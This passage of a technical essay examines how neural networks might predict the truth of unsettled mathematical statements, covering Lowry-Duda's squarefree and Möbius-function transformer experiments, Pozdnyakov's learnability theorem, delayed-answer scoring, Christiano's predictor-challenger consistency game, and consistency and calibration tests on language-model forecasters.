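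For the 1,000 programs, c = 0.6 and q = 1, so the share that ever halt must be between 0.6 and 1. Among the programs that timed out, the data alone are consistent with any halting fraction from 0 to 1. A million more labelled programs would make the estimates of c and q more precise but would not narrow this range.

This is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the statements a predictor was trained on and those it is asked about. Statisticians can often correct milder cases by reweighting. For example, if statements about gaps between primes make up 1% of the training set but 50% of the questions people will ask, each such statement can be counted fifty times in training. That works only if the training set has some examples of each kind, and if the labelled statements of each kind are true as often as the unlabelled ones. Statements that the labelling method can't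 settle never appear in the training set, so there is nothing to reweight.

The axioms already determine whether any provable or refutable statement is true, so deduction could in principle settle it. But a network that hasn't carried out the deduction needs some assumption that connects hard statements to easy ones.

### Whether simple rules carry over

The most natural assumption is that a simple rule that explains the easy cases also holds for the hard ones. This is true of multiplication, where the method for three-digit numbers also works for thirty-digit numbers. The assumption is less reliable when several simple rules fit the easy cases. For primes near 1,000, for example, the constant 0.54 and the formula 3.75/ln N both fit.

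Experiments with language models give mixed support. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, based on which questions thousands of existing models had answered correctly. They then trained each model on one level and tested it on the others. The benefit of training usually shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before.

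*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for tasks such as planning, where a model might be trained on three-step problems and tested on five-step ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder problems, though accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

These experiments measure generalisation only to questions whose answers the researchers know. Even a question that most language models get wrong may be easy to settle by other means, whereas every method people have tried on an open conjecture has failed. Going from easy to hard questions in a dataset is therefore probably a smaller step than going from settled to unsettled mathematics.

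### Scoring answers that arrive late

Many hard statements are eventually settled as computers get faster and mathematicians find proofs, so developers can record a network's predictions and score them when the answers arrive. Late answers are a minor problem if the delay has a known limit. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a simple method for a learner that makes a sequence of predictions. If answers arrive at most n rounds late, n copies of the learner can take turns predicting. Each copy then gets its answer before its next turn, so the usual guarantees hold for each copy, but learning is slower.

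As computations get harder, the delay grows without limit, and no number of copies is enough. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows how this can make total scores misleading. In its example, a forecaster predicts a fair coin once before seeing the result, a new coin ten times before seeing that result, a third coin 100 times, and so on. The penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction is always 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25 each time and a total of 27.75 over the first three coins. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty gets a penalty of 0 for heads and 1 for tails. If the third coin lands heads, the gambler's total is at most 11, which looks better than the best forecaster's. If it lands tails, the total is at least 100. Each new coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so the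 ranking keeps reversing however long the contest lasts.

The same pattern could occur in mathematics. If thousands of statements all depend on the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster who guesses right about it will look accurate on all of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues' solution is to compare forecasters on only some of their predictions, chosen so that each is made after the answer to the previous one has arrived. In the coin example, this means counting one prediction per coin. The gambler's average loss is then 0.5 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the honest forecaster's advantage eventually becomes clear. They proved that an algorithm based on this idea converges to the best possible predictions on any sequence of questions where one of the forecasters it consults already makes those predictions. The algorithm is impractical, and their bounds on how long it takes to converge are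 extremely weak.

The theorem also covers only questions that someone eventually answers. The 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of pi can be computed for every n, and a learner should be able to do well by assigning a probability of about 0.1 to the digit being a 7 until it can compute it. But running a program never shows that it will run forever, so a forecaster who wrongly predicts that such a program will halt is never penalized.

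Garrabrant and colleagues proved their result for random outcomes, where the correct probabilities are well defined. They deliberately set aside the question of what probabilities a reasoner with limited resources should give to deterministic facts such as the digits of pi. Scoring forecasts against answers that arrive late can therefore show which of two forecasters did better, but it does not define the correct probabilities for such facts.

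### Raising the budget in steps

Developers can produce answers themselves instead of waiting for them to arrive by chance. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest training a learner on small computations and having it predict medium-sized ones, which developers can still run to check the predictions. Developers can then train the learner on the medium-sized results and use it to predict large ones. This directly tests how well networks generalize from easier computations to harder ones, and developers can keep the networks that do it well. The method still requires that going from medium to large computations resemble going from small to medium.

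In the example of the 1,000 programs, 600 halted within the original limit. Suppose that a limit a thousand times longer catches another 100, and a further thousandfold increase catches 33 more. If each further increase catches a third as many as the one before, the total approaches 750, the number of programs that eventually halt. About 17 of the 267 programs still running would then halt eventually, so each should get a probability of about 0.06. A network trained only on the first set of runs would have given these programs 0.6 or 1, depending on how the developers treated timeouts.

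The estimate of 0.06 depends on the pattern continuing, which no feasible run can confirm. The results up to 7.5 million years would be the same even if all 267 remaining programs stopped after that point.

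## What networks trained on number theory have learned

Number theory is useful for testing what a trained network has learned. A computer can label millions of statements about whole numbers as true or false, and mathematicians can often work out by hand how probable such a statement is given partial information. They can then compare the network's answers with these probabilities.

The best-studied example concerns two closely related functions. A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree and 12 = 2² × 3 is not. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree. If n is squarefree, μ(n) is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, so μ(15) = 1 and μ(30) = −1.

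The obvious way to compute either function is to factor n, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Factoring a number with hundreds of digits can be infeasible, but a computer can easily factor numbers below 10<sup>13</sup> and so generate as many training examples as needed.

About 6/π² of all whole numbers are squarefree, so always answering "squarefree" gives the correct answer 60.79% of the time. The most common value of the Möbius function is 0, and always guessing 0 gives the correct value 39.20% of the time. The values 1 and −1 each account for about 30.4% of numbers.

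### Hiding the squares

An ordinary network trained to predict whether n is squarefree, given n itself, slowly learns to recognise multiples of 4, 9, 25 and other small squares. Answering "no" for these multiples and "yes" for all other numbers is right about 96.7% of the time. *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) credits this observation to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who expected that more training would bring accuracy close to 100% but teach people almost nothing.

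Lowry-Duda wanted to know whether a network could find anything beyond divisibility by small squares, so he chose an input that obscured it. He gave the network the remainders of n after division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For example, 25 becomes 1 (for 2), 1 (for 3), 0 (for 5) and so on. Together the remainders uniquely identify every whole number up to about 10<sup>219</sup>, so the network still had all the information about n. But the only apparent way to tell from them whether 4 divides n is to reconstruct n, which takes a substantial calculation.

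The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with four layers and just over 10 million weights. Lowry-Duda drew two million random numbers up to 10<sup>13</sup>, trained the network on 1.8 million of them to minimise the log score, and kept the rest for testing. After at most 200,000 examples, the network predicted whether a number was squarefree with 70.64% accuracy. A similar network predicted the Möbius function with 50.98% accuracy. Longer training and different settings did not improve on this.

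All of the second network's predictive power came from recognising which numbers were squarefree, and it did not learn to tell 1 from −1. The proportion of its guesses that went to each changed during training, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. When Lowry-Duda trained a network on squarefree numbers only, so that only the sign was left to predict, it was right about half the time.

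### How the rule came to light

One possible explanation was that the network had learned to reconstruct n, at least roughly. Lowry-Duda tested this by training similar networks on related tasks:

- Given the remainders for the first ten primes, the network could not recover n.
- Given all 100 remainders, it could not tell whether n was in the lower or upper half of the range.
- It did poorly at predicting the remainder of n after division by 4.
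- Without the remainder for 3, it could not predict that remainder from the others.
- Given remainders for the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1,223, it could not predict squarefreeness better than chance.

The last failure surprised him, because those remainders also identify n. It suggested that the network depended on particular primes, so he gave it only the remainders for 2 and 3. Accuracy was 70.1%, almost as high as with all 100.

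This turned a question about 10 million weights into one about arithmetic. If n is not squarefree, a small square such as 4 or 9 probably divides it, so a small prime does too. The remainders show directly which small primes divide n. The network was using divisibility by 2 as a sign of possible divisibility by 4.

### Calculating the probabilities

Lowry-Duda derived the exact probabilities with generating functions, but there is a shorter derivation. For any prime p, the probability that a random whole number is not divisible by p² is 1 − 1/p². These events are independent for different primes, so multiplying the probabilities for all primes gives 6/π², the probability that the number is not divisible by the square of any prime.

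Now suppose that p divides n. Then p² also divides n with probability 1/p, so the factor 1 − 1/p² in the product becomes 1 − 1/p. The ratio of the new factor to the old is p/(p + 1), which gives

P(squarefree | p divides n) = p/(p + 1) × 6/π².

If a prime q does not divide n, then q² cannot divide it either. The factor 1 − 1/q² becomes 1, and

P(squarefree | q does not divide n) = q²/(q² − 1) × 6/π².

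For several primes, the adjustments multiply. (The paper's combined formula has 1/(p + 1) where p/(p + 1) should stand, apparently a misprint, since its worked figures for even numbers use the correct factor.)

An even number is squarefree with probability 0.405 and an odd number with probability 0.811. Classifying every odd number as squarefree and every even number as not squarefree is therefore right 70.3% of the time (½ × 0.595 + ½ × 0.811). This rule uses only the remainder mod 2 and does about as well as the network did with 100 remainders.

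Adding divisibility by 3 splits the numbers into four groups:

| Numbers | Share of all numbers | Probability of being squarefree | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 0.912 | Yes |
| Odd multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 0.608 | Yes |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 0.456 | No |
| Multiple of 6 | 1/6 | 0.304 | No |

The best guess still depends only on whether n is even, so accuracy stays at 70.3%, but the log score improves. Lowry-Duda reports only accuracy, but the ideal log scores can be calculated from the probabilities above. A forecaster who gives the exact probability for each group has an expected log penalty of 0.670 with no information about n, 0.580 knowing whether n is even, and 0.543 also knowing whether it is divisible by 3. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what this network learned, because training lowered its log penalty without lowering its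 error rate.

Using more primes barely changes the accuracy. Whether an even number with no small odd factors is squarefree depends almost entirely on whether 4 divides it, so the probability approaches 1/2 from below and the best guess remains "no". Among odd numbers, the guess first changes for multiples of 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which are squarefree with probability 0.443, but only one number in 210 is an odd multiple of 105. Lowry-Duda calculated an accuracy of 70.34% for a rule that uses the first 25 primes. The network's 70.64% comes from a table of results for 20,000 numbers, where chance typically moves the accuracy by about 0.3 points, so the two accuracies are consistent.

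The same table suggests that the network used more than the prime 2. It called 12,655 of the 20,000 numbers (63%) squarefree, whereas a rule based only on evenness would call half of them squarefree, so it must have called many even numbers squarefree. This barely lowers accuracy if those numbers have no small odd factors, because such even numbers are squarefree with probability just under 1/2.

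The formula also explains why the second hundred primes were useless. A multiple of 547 is squarefree with probability 0.607, compared with 0.608 for numbers in general. No number below 10<sup>13</sup> has more than four different prime factors that large, so these primes can never change the guess by bringing the probability below 1/2.

The network also did not need to know anything about the sign to reach 50.98% on the Möbius function. Lowry-Duda points out that guessing 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones is right about 50% of the time. A better rule guesses 1 for odd numbers that are not multiples of 3 and 0 for all others. Guessing 0 is better for odd multiples of 3 because the value 0 has probability 0.392 there, while each sign has probability 0.304. Based on the figures in the table, this rule is right 51.5% of the time.

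### Why the sign looks random

Number theorists had good reason to expect that the sign of the Möbius function μ(n) would be hard to predict. An informal principle called Möbius randomness holds that μ does not correlate with any reasonable sequence. A sequence f does not correlate with μ if the average of μ(n)f(n) over all n up to N goes to zero as N grows.

Even when f is always 1, the claim is equivalent to the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. If the signs behaved like coin tosses, the sum of μ(n) up to N would grow only slightly faster than the square root of N. A precise version of this growth bound is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

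A stronger and vaguer form of the principle covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits. This form would be false if μ could be computed in polynomial time, because μ correlates with itself. Lowry-Duda considers it unknown whether the principle means that machine learning must struggle, or whether a network could still act as an approximate oracle. A computer can evaluate a trained network of moderate size quickly, so a sufficiently strong form of the principle would rule out success at predicting μ.

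*On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves limits on several standard training methods. The theorem closest to the experiment with remainders concerns a network that receives the remainders of n after division by d different primes, where n is a random number below the product of those primes. The remainder r for a prime p is represented as a point r/p of the way round a circle. The network is fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It can have any depth and width, and its starting weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

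The training method, noisy gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps like ordinary training, but each step averages over all possible inputs, caps the size of the gradients at R and adds random noise of size τ. The theorem requires the number of steps T, the cap R and 1/τ to grow no faster than some fixed power of d.

Under these conditions, the trained network almost certainly does no better, in average squared error, than a function that always outputs 0. That function's error is the share of squarefree numbers, about 0.608. For any fixed powers c and A, the probability that the network improves on this by 1/d<sup>c</sup> or more is below 1/d<sup>A</sup> once d is large enough.

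This is compatible with a network that identifies squarefree numbers perfectly. If 1 and −1 are equally likely for such a number, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, 0, so identifying squarefree numbers does not reduce the error. To beat the zero function, the network needs some information about the sign.

### How the proof works

The proof combines a symmetry of the network with a classical result in number theory:

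1. Rotating the points on their circles has the same effect as adding a fixed number k to n, wrapping round at the top of the range. The random starting weights favour no direction, so training is as likely to succeed on the shifted function μ(n + k) as on μ(n). A network that could learn μ could learn every shifted copy.
2. Each training step depends on averages of the target multiplied by some other function. Let α be the largest value that the squared correlation between such a function and a shifted copy of μ can have, averaged over all shifts. If α is tiny, a step contains almost no information about which copy is the target, and the noise hides what little there is.
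3. For this encoding, α equals the largest squared correlation between μ and any character. Characters here are regular waves of the form e<sup>2πinθ</sup>. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that the correlation of μ with such waves shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/log X, where X is the size of the range.
4. The probability of improving on the zero function by at least ε is at most (R/2τ)√(Tα) + α/ε. Since α shrinks faster than any power of d can grow, this goes to zero.

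The bound on the chance of success depends heavily on α. For example, with R/τ = 1,000, a million steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.005 when α is 10<sup>−16</sup>. When α is 10<sup>−8</sup>, the bound is about 50, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem applies for large enough d but does not specify how large.

Pozdnyakov proved similar results for numbers written as digits in a prime base, which required new estimates for characters built from the digits. He also covered kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, and algorithms that learn only by querying approximate correlations with the target.

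A large enough neural network can represent any calculation. For Boolean functions, a calculation that takes t steps fits in a network whose size is proportional to t². Weights that let a network factor n and output μ(n) therefore exist if the network is large enough, but this kind of training would almost never find them.

### Ways around the theorem

Any method that learns the Möbius function must break one of the theorem's assumptions. Pozdnyakov lists three ways: encode the numbers differently, use a method that is sensitive to rotations of the input, or use a training method outside the families he studied. None of these is hard, since a transformer that reads digits as symbols, learns its own encoding of them and trains on random samples breaks all the assumptions. The theorem therefore does not explain why Lowry-Duda's transformers failed to learn the sign, although their failure fits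 the same pattern.

The two mathematicians disagree about what better methods would achieve. Pozdnyakov expects that nobody can learn the Möbius function in any meaningful sense. Lowry-Duda expects that others can beat his own networks, and he set a public challenge to distinguish μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 more than 51% of the time. The inputs must be computable in time bounded by a fixed power of log n, which excludes giving the network the factors of n. If Pozdnyakov is right, no efficient method can do much better than assigning probability 1/2 to each sign when n is squarefree.

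Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026) showed in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory* that μ, restricted to squarefree numbers up to R, belongs to a class of functions so varied that any algorithm able to learn all of them from random samples, whatever the distribution, needs a number of samples proportional to R. For numbers up to 10<sup>13</sup>, that could be far more than 1.8 million. But the result applies only to algorithms that must succeed on the whole class. An algorithm designed for μ alone could factor each number and would need no examples.

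### Beyond the training range

The rule behind the squarefree predictions should work equally well for much larger numbers, because remainders of numbers near 10<sup>100</sup> are spread just as evenly as those of numbers below 10<sup>13</sup>, and the share of even numbers that are squarefree stays close to 0.405. This confidence comes from the derivation, since a test score from the training range could not justify it.

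Other networks trained on number theory have done much worse outside that range. In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) trained a network on 200,000 primes between 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>9</sup> to recognise seven special kinds of prime. These included twin primes, which have another prime two above or two below them; isolated primes, which have neither; and safe primes, which are primes p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. The network's inputs included various remainders, the size of the prime and the gap to the previous prime.

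The preprint measures recall, the fraction of primes of a given kind that the network correctly identifies. The last column here is the average of the twin and isolated figures:

| Size of the primes | Safe | Twin | Isolated | Twin–isolated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> (training range) | 0.997 | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.88 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.986 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.86 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.904 | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.83 |
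| 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.471 | 0.639 | 0.944 | 0.79 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.077 | 0.527 | 0.984 | 0.76 |

Kakkar emphasises the rise in recall for isolated primes. Twin primes become rarer among larger primes, as a conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood predicts, and he argues that the network's boundary between twin and isolated primes became sharper. He reasons that the rise must be a real improvement because recall does not depend on how common each kind is.

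The table supports a simpler explanation, that the network answered "isolated" more often. Every prime is either twin or isolated, so this would make it recognise more isolated primes and miss more twins. The falling average suggests that it became worse at telling them apart. The gap to the previous prime is enough to identify about half the twins, because a gap of 2 proves that p is a twin. A recall of 0.527 is barely above half, though the average over three repeated runs was 0.611.

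Three networks that differed only in their random seeds performed almost identically in the training range for Sophie Germain primes, which are primes p for which 2p + 1 is also prime. Their recall averaged 0.998 there, but at 10<sup>16</sup> it was 0.968, 0.546 and 0.481. This is a small example of Taylor's worry about candidates that agree on every easy case and differ on the hard ones, although here a computer could still check the hard cases and find the best network. Kakkar acknowledges that recall is reliable only within about two to four orders of magnitude of the training range.

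The network's outputs also can't be read directly as probabilities, because Kakkar gave positive examples more weight in the loss to stop the network from ignoring rare kinds of prime. For safe primes, the weight was 24.9. If a fraction q of a group of primes is safe and the weight is w, the output that minimizes the loss is wq/(wq + 1 − q). A prime with a 4% chance of being safe should therefore get an output of about 0.5. The weighted outputs are useful for listing candidates, but anyone who wants a probability has to undo the weighting.

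*Machine learning automorphic forms for black holes* (Jejjala, Nampuri and colleagues, 2025) reports similar limits with modular forms, highly symmetric functions that physicists use to count the states of certain black holes. Each function has a weight, a number that describes how it changes under its symmetries. The networks had to predict the weight from some of the early coefficients in the function's series. In one family, the average error was 0.16% for negative weights and 35.6% for positive weights. In another, the errors were 0.04% and 383%. The networks with large errors fitted their training examples far better than the held-out ones, so they had probably memorised much of the training data.

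Even the successful networks did poorly on weights outside the range used in training. Jejjala and colleagues expected this, because the theorem that networks can approximate any well-behaved function applies only within a bounded region. Yet the first family, powers of a function called η, follows a simple rule for every weight. Apart from a leading power of q, the series for η<sup>n</sup> starts 1 − nq, and its weight is n/2, so the weight is minus half the ratio of the second coefficient to the first. This rule may have been hard for the networks to learn, because the researchers rescaled each list of coefficients and the first two can become vanishingly small beside the rest.

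In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) found that even simple networks can learn to add numbers far outside their training examples if the input format and the rule for carrying are suitable. Addition repeats the same small calculation at every digit, so a network that has learned that calculation can apply it to longer numbers. The researchers knew this structure in advance and chose the format to suit it, but a person training a network on open conjectures would not know which format to choose.

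### Predicting and computing

The network made its predictions from a statistical association, without determining whether a particular even number was a multiple of 4. Lowry-Duda found that mathematicians who heard his results tended to look instead for ways to compute μ(n) from the remainders, which the network was not doing. A statistical association can still justify a probability for a reasoner with limited time, and someone who knows only that n is even can reasonably give 0.405 as the probability that n is squarefree.

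Some networks do learn to compute. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) concerns sequences in which each number is the remainder, after division by m, of the previous number multiplied by one constant and added to another. The researchers found that their transformers identified the prime factors of m and used remainders for those factors to simplify the problem, including for values of m not seen in training. A short exact procedure exists for these sequences, but nobody knows one for the Möbius function.

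A high score alone does not show which of the two a network has learned. Lowry-Duda describes small transformers as one-sided oracles, whose predictions come without explanations. If a network predicts well, the inputs contain useful information about the answer. If it predicts badly, the inputs may lack that information, or the network may be too small or have seen too few examples.

People have also supplied explanations for other networks. Bieri, Costa and colleagues trained networks that predict the rank of elliptic curves with high accuracy. They measured which inputs influenced the predictions and compared the results with Mestre–Nagao sums, formulas number theorists already used to estimate the rank. Huang, Jackson and Lee trained a transformer on pairs of Dyck paths, which are zigzag paths that never fall below their starting level. They used the network's attention patterns, which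 show how strongly it links different parts of the input, to derive a new description of an algorithm for matching the paths.

These results weaken the claim that a trained network has to remain a black box, but they also support Taylor's view that training alone leaves the question unanswered. The squarefree network learned a real statistic that its developer had not expected, but only his analysis turned it into a formula that gives exact probabilities, applies to numbers of any size and makes the network unnecessary. He could do this without deciphering the weights because two remainders accounted for nearly all of the network's success. A network that predicts the truth of arbitrary conjectures may rely on thousands of weak associations, and removing its inputs one group at a time might never leave a rule short enough to prove.

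## Checking probabilities when the answer is unknown

Although we can't score a predictor's probability for an unsettled conjecture, we can compare it with the predictor's probabilities for related statements. If a predictor gives both a conjecture and its negation a probability of 0.6, at least one probability is wrong, whichever statement is true. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano sketched a way to use such comparisons to train a network, so that it could learn about sentences too hard for anyone to label.

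### A predictor and a challenger

Christiano proposed training two programs against each other. The predictor assigns a probability to any sentence in a simple logical language, and the challenger looks for sentences whose probabilities conflict. The language uses variables instead of a symbol for "for all", so a sentence such as x + 0 = x counts as true if it holds for every value of x. The programs also receive a growing list of observed facts.

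The challenger can use four checks:

- **Splitting:** for any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).
- **Substitution:** if A contains a variable and A′ is the same sentence with a particular term in its place, then P(A and A′) = P(A), because the general claim already includes the particular one.
- **Obvious equivalence:** if two sentences are trivially equivalent, they have the same probability. Christiano did not define "obvious".
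- **Observation:** an observed fact has probability 1.

In each round, the challenger picks a check and the sentences to test. Separate copies of the predictor then assign a probability to each sentence, so the predictor can't adjust one answer to fit another. If the answers fail the check, the predictor receives a penalty and the challenger earns a reward. Christiano suggested measuring the violation by the total divergence between the predictor's probabilities and the nearest consistent set. This is the same divergence that appeared in the derivation of what the log score rewards.

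Suppose the predictor gives A a probability of 0.7, "A and B" 0.5, and "A and not-B" 0.4. The last two should add up to 0.7, but they add up to 0.9. Suppose also that the predictor will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true. A bettor sells the predictor tickets on "A and B" and "A and not-B" for a total of $0.90 and buys a ticket on A for $0.70. If A is true, the bettor pays out $1 on one of the tickets sold and collects $1 on the ticket bought, and if A is false, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps $0.20 either way.

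The nearest consistent probabilities are about 0.76, 0.43 and 0.33, and the penalty is about 0.03. Replacing the original three probabilities with these also lowers the total log penalty by about 0.03 in every possible case. For the log score, the largest improvement that can be guaranteed without knowing which statements are true equals the divergence from the nearest consistent set.

Christiano pointed out that the four checks are enough to ensure coherence. If a predictor passed every possible check, its probabilities would correspond to a probability distribution over models in which all the observed facts hold, as in Gaifman's theorem. No real predictor can pass every check, because it would have to be logically omniscient.

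If the challenger used only the observation check, the game would reduce to supervised training on settled statements, and the predictor's probabilities would not have to be logically consistent. The other checks extend the training to unsettled statements. For example, the challenger can go through a long calculation line by line. If the predictor gives the first line a probability near 1 but the result a lower one, its probabilities for at least one pair of neighbouring lines must conflict.

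At the other extreme, the predictor could record every constraint the challenger had raised and answer with the centre of the region of probabilities that satisfies them, without analysing the sentences at all. The challenger would then do all the reasoning by choosing which steps to examine, much as a program does when it searches for a proof.

### Enforcing mathematical induction

Christiano showed that the challenger can enforce mathematical induction even though it does not appear in any of the four checks. Induction is the rule that a property holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and always carries over from n to n + 1.

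Let S be the claim that F(n) implies F(n + 1) for every n. Suppose the predictor gives "F(0) and S" a probability of 0.98 but "F(1,000,000) and S" only 0.05. The challenger asks about "F(500,000) and S". If the answer is 0.90, most of the drop lies in the upper half, so the challenger asks about 750,000 next. After 20 questions, the challenger has found a number n for which "F(n) and S" has a higher probability than "F(n + 1) and S". These probabilities are inconsistent, because the first statement implies the second.

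The conflict may be very small by then, because the predictor could spread the drop of 0.93 evenly over a million steps, with less than a millionth at each. Since the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, the penalty would be negligible. Christiano noted that a cleverer challenger can limit this loss. One way is to take longer strides. S implies that F(n) implies F(n + 2) for every n, which in turn implies that F(n) implies F(n + 4), and so on. After 19 doublings the stride is 524,288, and seven strides of different lengths lead from 0 to exactly 1,000,000. The argument now has 26 steps, so at least one must contain a drop of about 0.03.

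Christiano thought this was probably a happy coincidence specific to induction. For other useful axioms, the predictor might lose nothing by giving them a low probability, even if it could recognise that they were true.

### Relevance and evidence short of proof

Christiano considered the scheme useless unless someone could make the challenger ask relevant questions. The challenger can always find more inconsistencies in the predictor's probabilities, so training never finishes. The predictor is guaranteed only to become consistent on the kinds of questions the challenger tends to ask. For example, a challenger could earn rewards indefinitely by asking about the factors of large numbers while the developers wanted to know about the Riemann hypothesis.

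He considered several remedies:

- Reward the challenger for finding errors in sentences that the predictor considers strongly related to the target sentence.
- Train a third function to estimate relevance, starting from the target and spreading to sentences logically connected with it.
- Favour short sentences, so that the predictor at least notices simple arguments.

He found no principled justification for the first two, and thought the third could not replace a measure of relevance. The first is also circular, because if the predictor wrongly treats a lemma as unrelated to a conjecture, the challenger gets little reward for examining the lemma, so the mistake can persist.

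The other problem is that the four rules don't require a predictor to heed good evidence that falls short of proof. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for a very long run of even numbers, and most mathematicians believe it. But a predictor can give each confirmed case probability 1 and the conjecture itself 0.01 without breaking any of the rules. The predictor may learn from experience that such evidence is usually reliable, and the challenger may learn to use it to guess where conflicts lie, but ignoring the evidence still earns no penalty.

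Christiano suggested that a person, or a network trained on people's judgments, could judge whether the predictor's answers are consistent. This would allow informal arguments and questions in ordinary language. But the challenger would then gain by manipulating the judge, and the judge would have to weigh partial conflicts against each other. Logical induction, a related idea supported by a theorem, replaces the challenger with a market of traders.

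### How consistent language models are

Researchers have applied similar checks to language models that forecast world events. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke simple rules such as negation when answering one-sentence forecasting questions. They used a separate measure of inconsistency for each rule, which made the results hard to compare or combine.

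*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common measure of how badly a model's probabilities violate each of ten rules. The measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model in a market whose payouts follow the log score. It equals Christiano's penalty, with the consistent probabilities as the weights in the divergence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation, which should sum to 1, score about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but they score about 0.06 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

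Of the original questions, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the study. GPT-4o wrote negations, rewordings and combinations of the questions. Most models then answered 5,000 sets of related questions, with a separate query for each question.

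The table gives results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on six of the ten rules. It also gives the correlation across models between inconsistency and forecasting error. Forecasting error is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. In each pair, the first figure is for questions from the forecasting sites and the second is for questions from news articles. The last column follows from the rules themselves.

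| Rule | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with forecasting error | Would 50% for every question pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 | Yes |
| A and a rewording of A have equal probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 | No |
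| The same product rule for three statements | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 | No |

The fourth rule is Christiano's splitting check applied to "A or B", and o1-mini broke it about 60% of the time. The tests used forecasts rather than mathematical statements, and the rates may not carry over to current systems because o1-mini is far from a leading model in 2026.

The last column may explain why some checks track accuracy better than others. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. This strategy passes seven of the ten. The three it fails include the two product rules, which correlated most strongly with forecasting error overall.

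The correlations come from a small set of models, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The combined consistency measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the models' forecasting errors, only modestly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

The researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions with the nearest consistent set, repeating the procedure up to four times. This made the answers more consistent on the rules used to correct them, but did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or forecasting accuracy.

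Making probabilities consistent is guaranteed to lower the total log penalty, but it can raise the penalty on a single statement. Suppose A is true and a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and not-A a probability of 0.5. The nearest consistent probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The total penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.58, but the penalty on A itself rises from 0.11 to 0.29. The correction improves the bad answer about not-A but worsens the good answer about A, because the consistency rule doesn't show which answer is more accurate.

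Consistency checks are more useful for comparing forecasters when nobody can score their forecasts yet. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028. An unproved conjecture has no date by which its answer will be known, so we might never be able to measure how well consistency correlates with accuracy on statements like it.

### Calibration on mathematics problems

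Measuring calibration requires known answers, so researchers use problems that have an answer key. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied how training affects a model's confidence in its own solutions. Developers commonly train reasoning models by having them write out a solution, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, so the model has no incentive to express doubt.

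One training method asks the model to state a confidence q along with its answer and gives it a reward of y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model does best by stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

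The log score would not work here, because a model could expect a higher reward for giving an answer it knew to be wrong, with zero confidence, than for making an honest attempt with an even chance of success. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 when p = 0 but about −0.19 when p = 0.5. This problem does not arise when a network only judges statements that someone else has chosen.

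Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on three mathematics datasets and five others on subjects such as trivia and science. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

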